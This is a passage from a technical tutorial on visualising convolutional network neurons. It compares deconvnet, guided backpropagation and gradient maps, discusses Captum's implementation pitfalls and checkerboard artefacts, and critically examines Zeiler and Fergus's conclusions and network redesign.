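The gradient describes how the activation would change if we changed each pixel very slightly. This is easy to check, but it doesn't tell us about larger changes. In the example, the gradient at the fifth pixel is 0, and raising that pixel from 4 to 5 doesn't change the activation. Raising it to 8 creates a rise of 5, which exceeds the existing maximum in its pooling region, and the activation goes from 4 to 6. A zero in a gradient map therefore doesn't mean that the pixel has no effect on the neuron.

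Guided backpropagation is best described as a picture of the excitatory evidence, meaning the patterns that were present in this image and reached the neuron through units where the total signal was positive. This is close to what most people want to know when they ask what made a neuron fire, but a full answer would also include inhibition, which the picture omits.

It is harder to say what the deconvnet's output represents. The backward rectifier selects patterns that would excite the neuron, whether or not the input contains them. That might be a reasonable way to show what the neuron responds to, but the switches place those patterns at positions taken from one photograph, including positions where the pattern is absent.

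*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the consequences with a small example. A unit computes $h_1 + 10h_2 - 100h_3 + 1000h_4$ plus a bias, and its four inputs have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0, so they contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0. The gradient method sends back 1, 10 and −100 to the first three inputs and nothing to the fourth, which is inactive. Guided backpropagation sends back only 1 and 10, to the first two. The deconvnet sends back 1, 10 and 1000 to the first, second and fourth, so the largest value goes to an input that contributed nothing.

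Kim and colleagues also combined the two modified rules in one formula. At each hidden layer, the signal $r$ passes through a unit only if $h \times r$ exceeds a threshold, where $h$ is the unit's activation. A threshold of zero gives guided backpropagation. Adding a tiny positive number to every $h$ gives the deconvnet, because no unit then has an activation of zero. Their own method raises the threshold so that only the units with the largest positive contributions pass a signal on.

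Another drawback of changing the rule is that the picture then depends on how the network is written. Both $\max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)$ and $2\max(x,0) - x$ compute the absolute value of $x$, and at $x = 3$ both have a gradient of 1. The deconvnet gives 1 for the second but 0 for the first, because it sends a signal back through the inactive rectifier as well as the active one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as lacking implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Their survey also describes both rules as suppressing signals in addition to those backpropagation suppresses, but this is true only of guided backpropagation, since the deconvnet lets through some signals that backpropagation would stop.

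People use modified rules mostly because gradient maps look like noise. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left 10 × 10 pixels of every image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random values, and trained a network on the altered images. Accuracy barely changed, yet the gradient maps were non-zero inside the useless patch. They took this as evidence that gradient maps can be inaccurate. We think the noise may accurately reflect the function the network learned, because a gradient measures what the network is sensitive to, and nothing in training forces a network to be completely insensitive to pixels that don't help it. Guided backpropagation also assigned non-trivial values to the patch, so its cleaner maps don't necessarily leave out what is irrelevant.

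Published pictures exaggerate the difference between the methods because they vary in how they are displayed as well as in the rule. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the image. A deconvnet picture usually keeps its signs and colours. A fair comparison of the three rules requires processing their outputs the same way after the backward pass.

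### Guided backpropagation and networks without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues were testing whether convolutional networks need max pooling, not trying to improve the deconvnet. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution that moves two pixels at a time. Their ImageNet network had 12 convolutional layers and fewer than 10 million weights. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of validation images, compared with 40.7% for the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues.

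Without switches, the deconvnet produces one fixed picture for each neuron, and this had worked only for the first three layers. Springenberg and colleagues attributed the failure at higher layers to invariance. A low-level neuron responds to roughly one pattern, which a single picture can show, but a high-level neuron responds to many patterns that look different. A usable picture would have to show one of those patterns, so it would have to depend on a particular image.

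Guided backpropagation makes the result depend on the image again by passing signals back only through rectifiers that were active in the forward pass. "Striving for Simplicity" says that this pattern of active units "substitutes the switches". The method still discards negative signals, which the paper describes as an advantage because those signals belong to units that lower the activation under study.

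To compare the rules on equal terms, they then replaced the strides in the trained network with 2 × 2 max pooling, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Even with switches, the deconvnet produced worse pictures, but this comparison was not quite fair because the network had never trained with pooling. As a control, they also used CaffeNet, a close copy of Krizhevsky's network that had trained with max pooling. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures than the deconvnet.

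These judgements, made by eye on a handful of photographs, establish that guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures, but not that it gives more accurate ones. There is also reason to doubt that sharpness is evidence of accuracy. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer alone has 110 × 110 × 96 = 1,161,600 rectifiers, each of which records whether one filter matched one patch of the photograph. That is four times the number of first-layer switches and nearly eight times the number of colour values in the image. When the backward pass uses such a detailed record, we should expect a sharp picture of the photograph whatever the neuron responds to. Later theoretical work on the backward rectifier, discussed below, supports this suspicion.

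In a network without pooling, the deconvnet's picture of a neuron doesn't depend on the photograph. That is an advantage in the first few layers, so the deconvnet is still a reasonable way to look at them. In higher layers, the practical choice is between the gradient and guided backpropagation. Guided pictures are easier to read, but we recommend always printing the gradient map of the same neuron beside them, because a feature that appears only in the guided picture would not be there if the method hadn't deleted the inhibition.

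### Layers that the 2013 network did not have

**Strided convolutions** need no new rule, since the transposed filter handles them, but using them in place of max pooling leaves the deconvnet with fewer switches. A typical residual network has one max pooling layer near the input and strided convolutions after that. A deconvnet signal from a deep neuron therefore passes through most of the network without using the photograph, and reaches the only switches close to the pixels.

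**Batch normalisation** rescales each feature map with numbers learned or estimated during training:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Once training is over, μ and σ are constants, so batch normalisation is a multiplication and a shift. The backward pass multiplies the signal by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ and leaves out the shift, as it does every other bias. Skipping this multiplication is riskier than skipping the reversal of contrast normalisation in Zeiler and Fergus's network, which did little harm. The factor differs from map to map, so skipping it changes how much each filter adds to the picture. If γ is negative, skipping it also swaps the filter's light and dark parts.

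The network also has to be in evaluation mode. In training mode, μ and σ are computed from the current batch, so the neuron's activation depends on the other images in the batch as well as the one under study.

**Residual connections** add a block's input to its output, $y = x + F(x)$, so the signal can skip the block. On the backward pass, the signal follows both routes and the two results are added at the block's input. Again, this requires no new rule, but the position of the rectifiers matters. In the original design, a rectifier follows each addition, so the backward rectifier acts on the total signal before it splits. Some later designs put the rectifiers inside the block and leave the shortcut clear, which lets a negative signal travel from the top of the network almost to the bottom without meeting a rectifier. The same rule removes most inhibition from the first kind of network and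 much less from the second, so their pictures aren't comparable.

This makes comparisons between architectures difficult to interpret. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) applied guided backpropagation to four networks, from AlexNet (41.8% error) to the residual network ResNet-101 (23.4%), and observed that the pictures were more sharply focused for the more accurate networks. They showed results for only two photographs. The networks also differ in their pooling, strides and shortcuts, so the sharper focus could come from what the networks learned or from how the backward signal travels through them.

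**Smooth activations** are the hardest case. GELU, which many recent networks use in place of the rectifier, multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. It behaves like a rectifier for large positive inputs, but for negative inputs it returns small negative numbers, down to about −0.17, and its slope is slightly negative below about −0.75.

Zeiler and Fergus rectified the backward signal because feature maps in a ReLU network can't be negative, but with GELU they can. GELU also doesn't divide units cleanly into active and silent ones, which a mask would require. There are several possible substitutes, and they give different results. Suppose a unit's input is −1, where the slope of GELU is about −0.08, and the signal returning to it is −4. If we apply the backward rectifier first, the signal becomes zero. If we multiply by the slope first, the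 signal becomes +0.33 and passes through the rectifier. We could also treat GELU as an ordinary rectifier on the way back, which blocks the signal because the input was negative. None of these is *the* deconvnet rule, so anyone showing a picture from such a network should say which one they used. The gradient requires no such choice, which seems to us a good reason to prefer it here.

### What current software does

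PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, computes gradients automatically, so implementing a deconvnet only requires changing backpropagation at the rectifiers. Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, does this by attaching a function called a hook to each rectifier. For the class `Deconvolution`, the hook takes the signal coming from above, sets its negative values to zero and passes on the result in place of the normal gradient. For `GuidedBackprop`, it does the same to the signal that PyTorch has already masked. These operations implement the formulas from the start of this section.

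`Deconvolution` starts from one of the network's outputs. Captum's `NeuronDeconvolution` starts from a single neuron, which the user specifies by layer and position. For example, (4, 1, 2) means feature map 4, row 1, column 2, counting from zero. If the user gives a range of positions, the function produces a picture for the sum of those neurons. A user can therefore easily select an entire feature map, but the result is not the single-neuron projection. Captum has matching functions for guided backpropagation and, as its *Neuron Attribution* page describes, for the plain gradient.

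Captum's documentation does not give a starting value for the backward pass, but its functions compute a modified gradient of the chosen number, so the pass starts from 1 rather than from the activation. This usually affects only the brightness of the picture, but it matters when the neuron is inactive. The original procedure then starts from zero and returns a blank image, whereas Captum returns a picture for a convolutional neuron even if its value is negative, so we need to check the activation separately before relying on the picture.

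Another problem with the example on Captum's *Deconvolution* page is that it starts from a class probability, the value after the softmax. A probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used the scores themselves. A backward pass from a probability also sends negative signals to all the other classes, and these mix with the positive ones before the first backward rectifier. It is better to give Captum a version of the network that stops before the softmax.

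The hooks also miss things. Captum looks for modules of the type `torch.nn.ReLU` and leaves everything else alone:

- It does not see a rectifier that the programmer wrote as a function call, `nn.functional.relu`. The documentation warns about this.
- It does not modify other activations such as GELU, leaky rectifiers or ReLU6 (a rectifier with an upper limit of 6), all of which keep their ordinary derivative.
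- It cannot attach hooks to models compiled with PyTorch's JIT, according to Captum's *FAQ*.
- If the network calls the selected layer's module several times, the result generally refers to the last call. Residual networks often reuse one rectifier module in this way.

The first two failures raise no error. The code issues the same message about setting hooks on ReLU activations whether or not it finds any. In a network that uses only GELU, `Deconvolution` returns the plain gradient, and a user could easily mistake it for a deconvnet picture and publish it.

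One quick check is to compare the supposed deconvnet result for a deep neuron with the plain gradient. If they are identical, the hooks almost certainly did nothing. Another check is to build the five-pixel network and run it with the same style of code as the real one. The deconvnet should return (0, 1, −1, 0, 0), or (0, 1, −2, 2, −1) if the tie is broken the other way. A result of (1, 0, −2, 1, 0) means the rectifiers kept their normal derivative.

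MindSpore's version hooks only its own `nn.ReLU` cells, so it has the same limitation as Captum's, but it automatically puts the network into evaluation mode, which Captum users must do themselves. Facebook's TorchRay replaces the rectifier's backward function while the user keeps a special context open.

### Checkerboard patterns

A projection sometimes has a fine, regular grid over it, which a reader could mistake for a texture that the neuron responds to. Whichever rule we use at the rectifiers, the grid can come from the transposed convolution. Batra's lecture slides work through a case with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and a filter $(x, y, z)$ whose copies lie two positions apart. The output is

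$$(ax,\; ay,\; az + bx,\; by,\; bz).$$

The middle position receives two terms and each of the others receives one. If all values equal 1, the output is (1, 1, 2, 1, 1), and a longer row of inputs gives alternating ones and twos. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) point out in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that this uneven overlap occurs whenever the stride does not divide the width of the filter. In two dimensions the effects of rows and columns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many terms as others.

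| Filter width and stride | Copies over one position, per dimension | Most against fewest in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 4 (AlexNet, layer 1) | 2 or 3 | 9 to 4 |
| 7 and 2 (Zeiler and Fergus, layer 1) | 3 or 4 | 16 to 9 |
| 3 and 2 (common in later networks) | 1 or 2 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | even |

When several such layers are stacked, their patterns often compound. Training doesn't reliably remove the effect. Odena and colleagues found checkerboards in image generators both before and after training, and even filters that overlap evenly can end up with weights that produce them.

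Zeiler and Fergus's best-known practical success was getting cleaner second-layer pictures by changing the first layer of Krizhevsky's network. As the table shows, that change also made the overlap in the deconvnet more even, lowering the ratio from 2.25 to about 1.8. Some of the improvement in the pictures may therefore have come from the deconvnet and not the network. The drop in classification error shows that the new network was better, but not that Zeiler and Fergus had correctly identified the old one's fault from the pictures.

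A checkerboard in a gradient map is accurate because, as Odena and colleagues note, the network really is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, for no good reason. But the checkerboard reflects the network's strides rather than the pattern that the neuron detects. It is therefore misleading in a deconvnet or guided backpropagation picture, which people read as an image of that pattern. Odena and colleagues suspect that max pooling causes a second, less regular kind of fine-grained noise.

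"Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts" recommends that generators enlarge the image first and then apply an ordinary convolution. A deconvnet can't do this, because it has to use the filters of the network it inspects. A trick from DeepDream, a program that alters photographs to excite a network, is more promising. DeepDream shifts the image slightly at every step, which cancels part of the checkerboard. For a projection, we can shift the photograph by a pixel or two in each direction, project the neuron each time, shift the results back and average them. A grid caused by the strides stays fixed to the pixel positions when the photograph moves, so it should fade in the average, while a real texture should remain. The average combines projections of several activations, so it is better to keep the original projection and use the average only to decide whether the grid is real.

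## Choosing the images and reading the pictures

A projection requires a photograph as well as a neuron. A neuron in a high layer will often be inactive for a photograph picked at random, and the original procedure then returns a blank image. Zeiler and Fergus therefore searched a dataset for the photographs that activate a feature map most strongly. Hadji and Wildes call this approach dataset-centric, because the pictures depend on which images we run through the network.

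### Finding the strongest activations

A practical version of the search has five steps:

1. Run every image in the dataset forwards through the network.
2. In each image, find the feature map's highest activation and note its position.
3. Keep the nine images with the highest values.
4. Run those nine images again, saving the switches this time, and project each of the nine activations separately.
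5. Print each projection beside its patch, the part of the photograph inside that neuron's receptive field.

Saving the switches only on the second run avoids storing hundreds of thousands of positions for each of 50,000 photographs. Taking only one activation from each image prevents near-duplicates. Neighbouring neurons in layer 5 of Zeiler and Fergus's network have receptive fields that are 139 pixels wide and start 16 pixels apart, so without this rule one photograph could fill several of the nine places.

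Ranking images by their highest activation suits the deconvnet because the highest activation identifies a single neuron. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) instead rank images by the feature map's mean activation, which can give a very different list. Suppose one photograph produces a 13 × 13 map with an activation of 50 at one position and zeros elsewhere, and another produces a map with an activation of 5 at every position. The first photograph ranks higher by maximum (50 against 5), but the second ranks higher by mean (5 against about 0.3). Ranking by mean therefore favours textures that fill the photograph, while ranking by maximum favours small, distinct patterns.

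Searching images that the network did not train on is also better, because some feature maps may respond strongly to details of particular training photographs. Zeiler and Fergus did this for their pictures of the fully trained network.

### Why nine pictures and not one

A single patch contains the pattern that excites the feature map, along with whatever else was in the photograph. With nine patches from different photographs, we can look for what they share. The number nine is arbitrary, but nine patches fill a 3 × 3 block and are few enough to take in at a glance.

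Zeiler and Fergus also wanted to show the feature map's invariance. They called the nine pictures a "non-parametric view of invariance" because they used real examples instead of a formula fitted around one optimal image. If the pictures show dogs in nine different poses, the feature map evidently responds to dogs in all of them.

However, the evidence for this comes more from the patches than from the projections. A layer-5 signal passes through no switches until it reaches layer 2, so differences between the nine projections come almost entirely from the switches of layers 2 and 1. These switches can move a value only a short distance from the centre of its pooling region, at most 8 pixels in layer 2 and 2 pixels in layer 1. The nine projections therefore show the same mixture of lower-level patterns arranged along nine different sets of contours.

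Suppose a feature map responds to left-facing dogs through one group of lower units and to right-facing dogs through another. The deconvnet will send its signal through both groups whichever way the dog in the photograph is facing. The projections may still look like dogs facing left and right, because the switches follow the dogs' outlines, but they can't show which group caused the response.

### What the strongest images leave out

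The top nine of 50,000 images are the top 0.018%. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a feature map's influence such extreme cases account for. They took ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, set each feature map to zero in turn, and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each ImageNet validation image. (The loss is the error measure that training reduces.) They averaged the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total, and called the result the feature map's impact on that image. Then they ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of the impacts, ignoring their signs:

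| Images included, strongest first | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block of layers | Share of impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 15 images make up 0.03% of the dataset but account for 0.26% of the impact, so they matter more than average. Still, a top-nine block leaves out the images that account for more than 99% of the impact.

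The strongest images can still be a good guide to what a feature map detects. A feature map that is mildly active on nearly every photograph can influence thousands of classifications without detecting anything in particular, much as a bias term does. Setting it to zero would disturb all of those classifications, and the measure would count each one. The table shows where a feature map influences the output, not which pattern it matches best.

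More worryingly, weaker activations may have a different cause. Oikarinen and Weng found a feature map in the last block of ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The top nine images would probably show only snow scenes, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the map also responds to anything else. Another feature map in the same block responded to birds across the whole range, although the kinds of bird differed between high and low activations.

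Printing more blocks from lower in the ranking helps, for example nine images from around the top 1% and nine from around the top 10%. The patches in these blocks are useful, but the projections add less. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, the deconvnet would send the same signal down through almost all the layers for an image of a skier and an image of a dog. For middling activations, we recommend reading the patches first and printing the activation beside each one.

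The search also can't find patterns that are missing from the dataset. If no photograph contains the pattern that would activate a feature map most, the top nine images will show the closest patterns available. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so a feature map that responds to any two dark spots above a third could easily have nine dog faces as its strongest images, and we would take it for a dog-face detector. Repeating the search on a dataset with few dogs would help to show whether the feature map responds to dog faces or to the simpler pattern of spots.

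### How far each picture extends

The receptive field determines how large a patch to print. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for its width in a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling region at step $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride at step $i$. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring inputs to step $l$. A region $k_l$ units wide has $k_l - 1$ gaps between its units, and each gap adds that distance to the field. For Zeiler and Fergus's network, the formula builds up the widths given earlier step by step:

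| Step | Width and stride | Distance between inputs (pixels) | Pixels added | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 and 2 | 4 | 16 | **27** |
| Pooling 2 | 3 and 2 | 8 | 16 | 43 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 and 1 | 16 | 32 | **75** |
| Convolution 4 | 3 and 1 | 16 | 32 | **107** |
| Convolution 5 | 3 and 1 | 16 | 32 | **139** |

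On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a layer-2 picture covers about 1.5% of the area, a layer-3 picture 11%, a layer-4 picture 23% and a layer-5 picture 39%. Each picture can contain only what fits in that area, so a layer-2 neuron can't respond to a whole dog unless the dog is less than 27 pixels across.

Patches near the edge of the photograph are smaller. Layer 5 has 13 neurons in each direction, and their receptive fields together span 12 × 16 + 139 = 331 pixels, which is 107 more than the photograph has. Roughly half of the excess lies beyond each edge, where the network pads its inputs with zeros. A neuron in the corner of the map therefore has only about 85 × 85 real pixels in its field. Code that always cuts out 139 × 139 pixels will fail there or print the wrong patch.

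Some pixels in the receptive field influence the neuron more than others. Araujo and colleagues point out that central pixels have more paths to the neuron than those at the edges. With three layers of filters that are three units wide and move one unit at a time, the field is seven pixels wide, and its pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths from one edge to the other. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Luo, Li and colleagues found that influence follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the full field.

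The deconvnet's signal returns along the same paths, so we should expect a projection to fade towards its edges for almost any neuron. The fading doesn't show that the neuron responds to something small and central.

In many later networks, the receptive field is larger than the photograph, so the patch is the entire photograph and gives a reader much less help in working out which part mattered. Araujo and colleagues, for example, give a receptive field of 483 pixels for the final feature maps of ResNet-50, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel photograph. We can still find the centre of the neuron's field from its position in the map, and marking that point on the photograph is better than giving no location.

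### What Zeiler and Fergus saw in each layer

Zeiler and Fergus published blocks for a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5. Choosing them at random matters, because it means that the figure was not a collection of the prettiest examples. They described the layers as follows:

- **Layer 2** responds to corners and to combinations of edges and colours.
- **Layer 3** captures textures, such as mesh patterns, and also text.
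- **Layer 4** is more specific to categories, with feature maps for dog faces and birds' legs.
- **Layer 5** shows entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network builds a hierarchy of features, with greater invariance in the higher layers. Larger receptive fields would produce part of this progression on their own. If we cut random patches from photographs of dogs, the 27-pixel patches would contain edges and bits of fur, while many 139-pixel patches would contain a whole head. The change from edges to objects therefore isn't strong evidence by itself. The nine patches from different photographs that all contain a dog's face are better evidence, since random patches would rarely match so closely.

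Two of their other experiments support the hierarchy without projections. In one, they trained a linear classifier on the outputs of each layer to sort the images in Caltech-256 into 256 object categories. Accuracy rose with each layer, from 24.6% for layer 1 to 39.6%, 46.0%, 51.3% and then 65.6% for layer 5. In the other, they shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs and measured how much the features changed. Small changes had a large effect on layer 1 and a much weaker one on layer 7, the last layer before the classifier. The network's output was stable when they shifted or enlarged an object, but usually not when they rotated it. These results make the general account of the layers credible, but neither can confirm that a particular feature map detects birds' legs.

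Zeiler and Fergus also noticed that the projections exaggerate the discriminative parts of an image, such as the eyes and noses of dogs. The feature map may give these parts large weights. But Hadji and Wildes observe that deconvnet pictures tend to emphasise edges and points of high contrast in the photograph. A dog's eyes and nose are often dark spots on lighter fur, so they might stand out even if the feature map gave them no special weight. We can't choose between these explanations from the projection alone.

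The nine patches for one layer-5 feature map show different foreground objects and seem to have little in common. In the projections, the objects largely disappear and the grass behind them remains, so Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the feature map focuses on grass. Someone looking only at the patches might call the feature map uninterpretable.

This example is the best argument for printing projections as well as patches. Foreground objects usually have strong outlines, so a method that only traced the photograph's edges should have reproduced them. The feature map's weights probably make it respond more strongly to fine, grass-like texture. Once the projections suggest grass, we can go back to the patches and confirm that they all contain it.

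The example still does not show that grass causes the activations. Photographs with grass tend to have other things in common, such as daylight, the colour green and a camera pointing slightly downwards, and a feature map could respond to any of these. The deconvnet also produced one fixed mixture of patterns rather than locating the grass separately in each photograph, and that mixture may look clearest wherever the photograph contains matching edges. A sensible next step would be to compare the activations for new photographs of the same kinds of object without grass, and of grass without the objects.

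Hadji and Wildes mainly object that interpretations of such pictures are subjective and usually come from the people who invented the method. A simple precaution is to have one person describe the nine patches and another describe the nine projections, without seeing each other's notes. If the descriptions agree, the projections have added little, but if they differ, as they might have over the grass, we have a hypothesis to test on new images.

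It also helps to look at the original files. According to its caption, the 2014 figure has compression artefacts caused by the conference's 30 MB submission limit, not by the deconvnet.

### Pictures of a network during training

Zeiler and Fergus used the same method to follow feature maps through training. They examined the network after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the 1.3 million training images. At each stage they found the strongest activation in the whole training set for a given feature map and projected it. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They saw this as a reason to train networks to full convergence.

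The pictures sometimes change abruptly from one stage of training to the next. Zeiler and Fergus explain that these jumps occur when a different image starts to produce the strongest activation. The sequences are hard to read because a very small change in the weights can replace the image. If two photographs give activations of 10.0 and 9.9, a 2% change in either activation can reverse their order, and the picture may switch from a dog to a lamp even though the feature map has hardly changed. Conversely, the same photograph may keep producing the strongest activation while the feature map's response to every other image changes.

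Measuring the feature map's activations on a fixed set of photographs at each stage would give a more reliable record. If the ranking of the photographs stays the same between stages, the feature map has settled. To see how the projection develops, we should keep the photograph and the position fixed, so that any change in the picture comes from the network.

The figure of 40 to 50 epochs is uncertain for two more reasons. The published sequence has no pictures between epochs 40 and 64, so it doesn't show when in that interval the upper layers settled. Zeiler and Fergus also lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, by hand whenever the validation error stopped improving. Smaller adjustments make every feature map change more slowly, so the training schedule may explain some of the late stability. It is safer to conclude that lower layers settle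 first than to name a particular epoch, and the validation error is a simpler guide to when to stop training.

### Redesigning Krizhevsky's network

In redesigning Krizhevsky's network, Zeiler and Fergus found several faults, but they did not find all of them with the deconvnet:

| What they looked at | What they noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters of their own network during training, printed directly | A few filters dominated the rest | Scaled down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1 |
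| First-layer filters of Krizhevsky's network, printed directly | Very high and very low frequencies, little in between | Filters of 7 × 7 instead of 11 × 11, stride of 2 instead of 4 |
| Second-layer projections of Krizhevsky's network | Aliasing artefacts | Stride of 2 instead of 4 |

Frequency here means how finely a pattern varies across the image. A filter with narrow stripes has a high frequency, and one with a broad patch of colour has a low frequency. The lack of middle frequencies was visible in the weights, so only the aliasing diagnosis depended on projections.

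Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, which then looks like a coarser one. For example, if stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a filter that moves 4 pixels at a time samples them at positions 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, which correspond to points 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 within the stripe pattern. The samples appear to move backwards through the pattern one pixel at a time, so the filter's outputs repeat only every 20 pixels. From these samples alone, the next layer can't distinguish 5-pixel stripes from 20-pixel ones. In general, the length over which a pattern repeats must be at least two strides, so reducing the stride from 4 to 2 lowers the shortest repeat length that avoids aliasing from 8 pixels to 4.

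The diagnosis is therefore plausible on theoretical grounds. Besides giving cleaner second-layer projections, the change made the first-layer filters more distinctive and left fewer of them "dead". The classification errors also fell:

| Network | Top-1 error, training | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Krizhevsky's network | 35.1% | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 33.1% | 38.4% | 16.5% |
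| Redesigned network with more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 18.8% | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice was wrong. Top-5 error fell by 1.6 percentage points, or about 800 of the 50,000 validation images. This fall is larger than the changes of up to 0.7 points that Zeiler and Fergus got by resizing the fully connected layers of Krizhevsky's network, so it is unlikely to be chance variation in one training run. Training error fell by almost as much as validation error, which suggests that the redesigned network fitted the images better instead of merely overfitting less.

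It is much less clear which change was responsible. The filter width and the first-layer stride changed together. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) reports a second-layer stride of 1 in Krizhevsky's network, and the new network used 2. Krizhevsky and colleagues had also split their network across two graphics processors and left out some of the connections in the middle layers, which Zeiler and Fergus restored. A proper test would have trained a separate network for each change, but at about 12 days per network, this required a lot of computing time in 2013.

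The redesign kept the same overall reduction in resolution through the second layer but moved part of it from the first convolution to the second. Neighbouring second-layer neurons are 8 pixels apart in both networks. Multiplying the strides of the first convolution, the pooling layer and the second convolution gives 4 × 2 × 1 in Krizhevsky's network and 2 × 2 × 2 in the new one. The second convolution's larger stride affects only how far apart the second-layer neurons are, not what each one computes, so any aliasing it causes could appear only in projections from layer 3 upwards.

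The "cleaner" pictures also cover smaller patches. By the receptive field formula, a second-layer neuron covers a patch 51 pixels wide in Krizhevsky's network and 27 pixels wide in the new one. A smaller patch contains fewer edges, which alone could make its projection look tidier. The more even overlap of the transposed filters, discussed earlier, may also have helped.

Later comparisons don't isolate the effect of the stride either. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) describes three networks trained with the same procedure and software, including a "Fast" one similar to Krizhevsky's, with a stride of 4, and a "Medium" one similar to Zeiler and Fergus's. According to *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015), Medium outperformed Zeiler and Fergus's original network, and Fast nearly matched the original despite its larger stride.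 Medium's advantage over Fast is consistent with a benefit from the smaller stride, but Fast also has smaller convolutional layers. Fast's closeness to the original network suggests that details of training can matter about as much as the redesign did.

Even if the smaller stride accounts for all of the drop in error, that drop doesn't show that each projection is accurate. A projection can misrepresent what a neuron responds to and still reveal a fault in the layer below. Aliasing in the first layer affects everything that passes through it, so it could show up in the projections of many second-layer neurons, including inaccurate projections. To find such a fault, Zeiler and Fergus only needed to recognise a defect common to many projections, not to know what any one neuron detects.

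The success also concerns the easiest projections, those from the second layer. A second-layer signal goes through only one set of switches on its way to the pixels, whereas a fifth-layer signal goes through a second set as well as three more layers of filters and backward rectifiers. Later work found that different fifth-layer neurons can produce nearly the same picture, and these are the pictures from which we are tempted to conclude that a neuron detects dogs or grass. Zeiler and Fergus offered other evidence for the fifth-layer pictures, from an experiment in which they covered parts of the photograph, and that evidence has to be judged separately.

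## Testing whether the picture changes with the neuron

The published fifth-layer pictures of dogs, keyboards and grass differ from one another in two ways at once. Zeiler and Fergus projected each feature map from its own nine strongest photographs, so whenever the neuron changed, the photograph changed too. A block of dog faces beside a block of keyboards would look much the same if the projections described only the photographs. To separate the two influences, we have to change one and keep the other:

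| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| A's strongest photograph | published picture | control |
| B's strongest photograph | control | published picture |

If the two pictures in a row look alike, the projection reflects the photograph rather than the neuron. The published blocks contain only the diagonal of this table, although the controls take little compute.

### The procedure

The test needs one forward pass and several backward passes:

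1. Run the photograph through the network and save the forward-pass record, meaning the switches and, if the backward rule uses them, the rectifier masks.
2. Project the neuron of interest, starting from 1.
3. Keep the record as it is. Select a neuron at the same position in another feature map of the same layer, and project it from 1 as well.
4. Repeat step 3 for several neurons chosen at random, and once for a mixture that gives every feature map a random positive value at that position.
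5. Bring all the projections to the same overall strength and compare them.

The position has to stay the same because a neuron elsewhere in the map has a different receptive field, so its picture would move regardless of its weights. Starting from 1 lets us include silent neurons, which would otherwise give a blank image.

Silent neurons, which the photograph did not activate, are the most informative controls. If a second active neuron produces the same dog face, it may also be a dog detector, and both pictures could be right. That explanation does not work if a silent neuron produces the same face.

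If the controls look like the original, the picture can't show what distinguishes this neuron from its neighbours. If they look different, the picture depends on the neuron but may still misrepresent it. A first-layer neuron always passes this test, because its projection is its own filter and every filter is different.

### Why the photograph already describes the neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi write the projection as a function of two things,

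$$\hat x = \phi^\dagger(e, r),$$

where $e$ selects the neuron (a 1 at its place and zeros elsewhere) and $r$ is the forward-pass record, which they call bottleneck information. The dagger marks the reversed network. For the deconvnet, $r$ contains only the switches, a point that *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) also makes.

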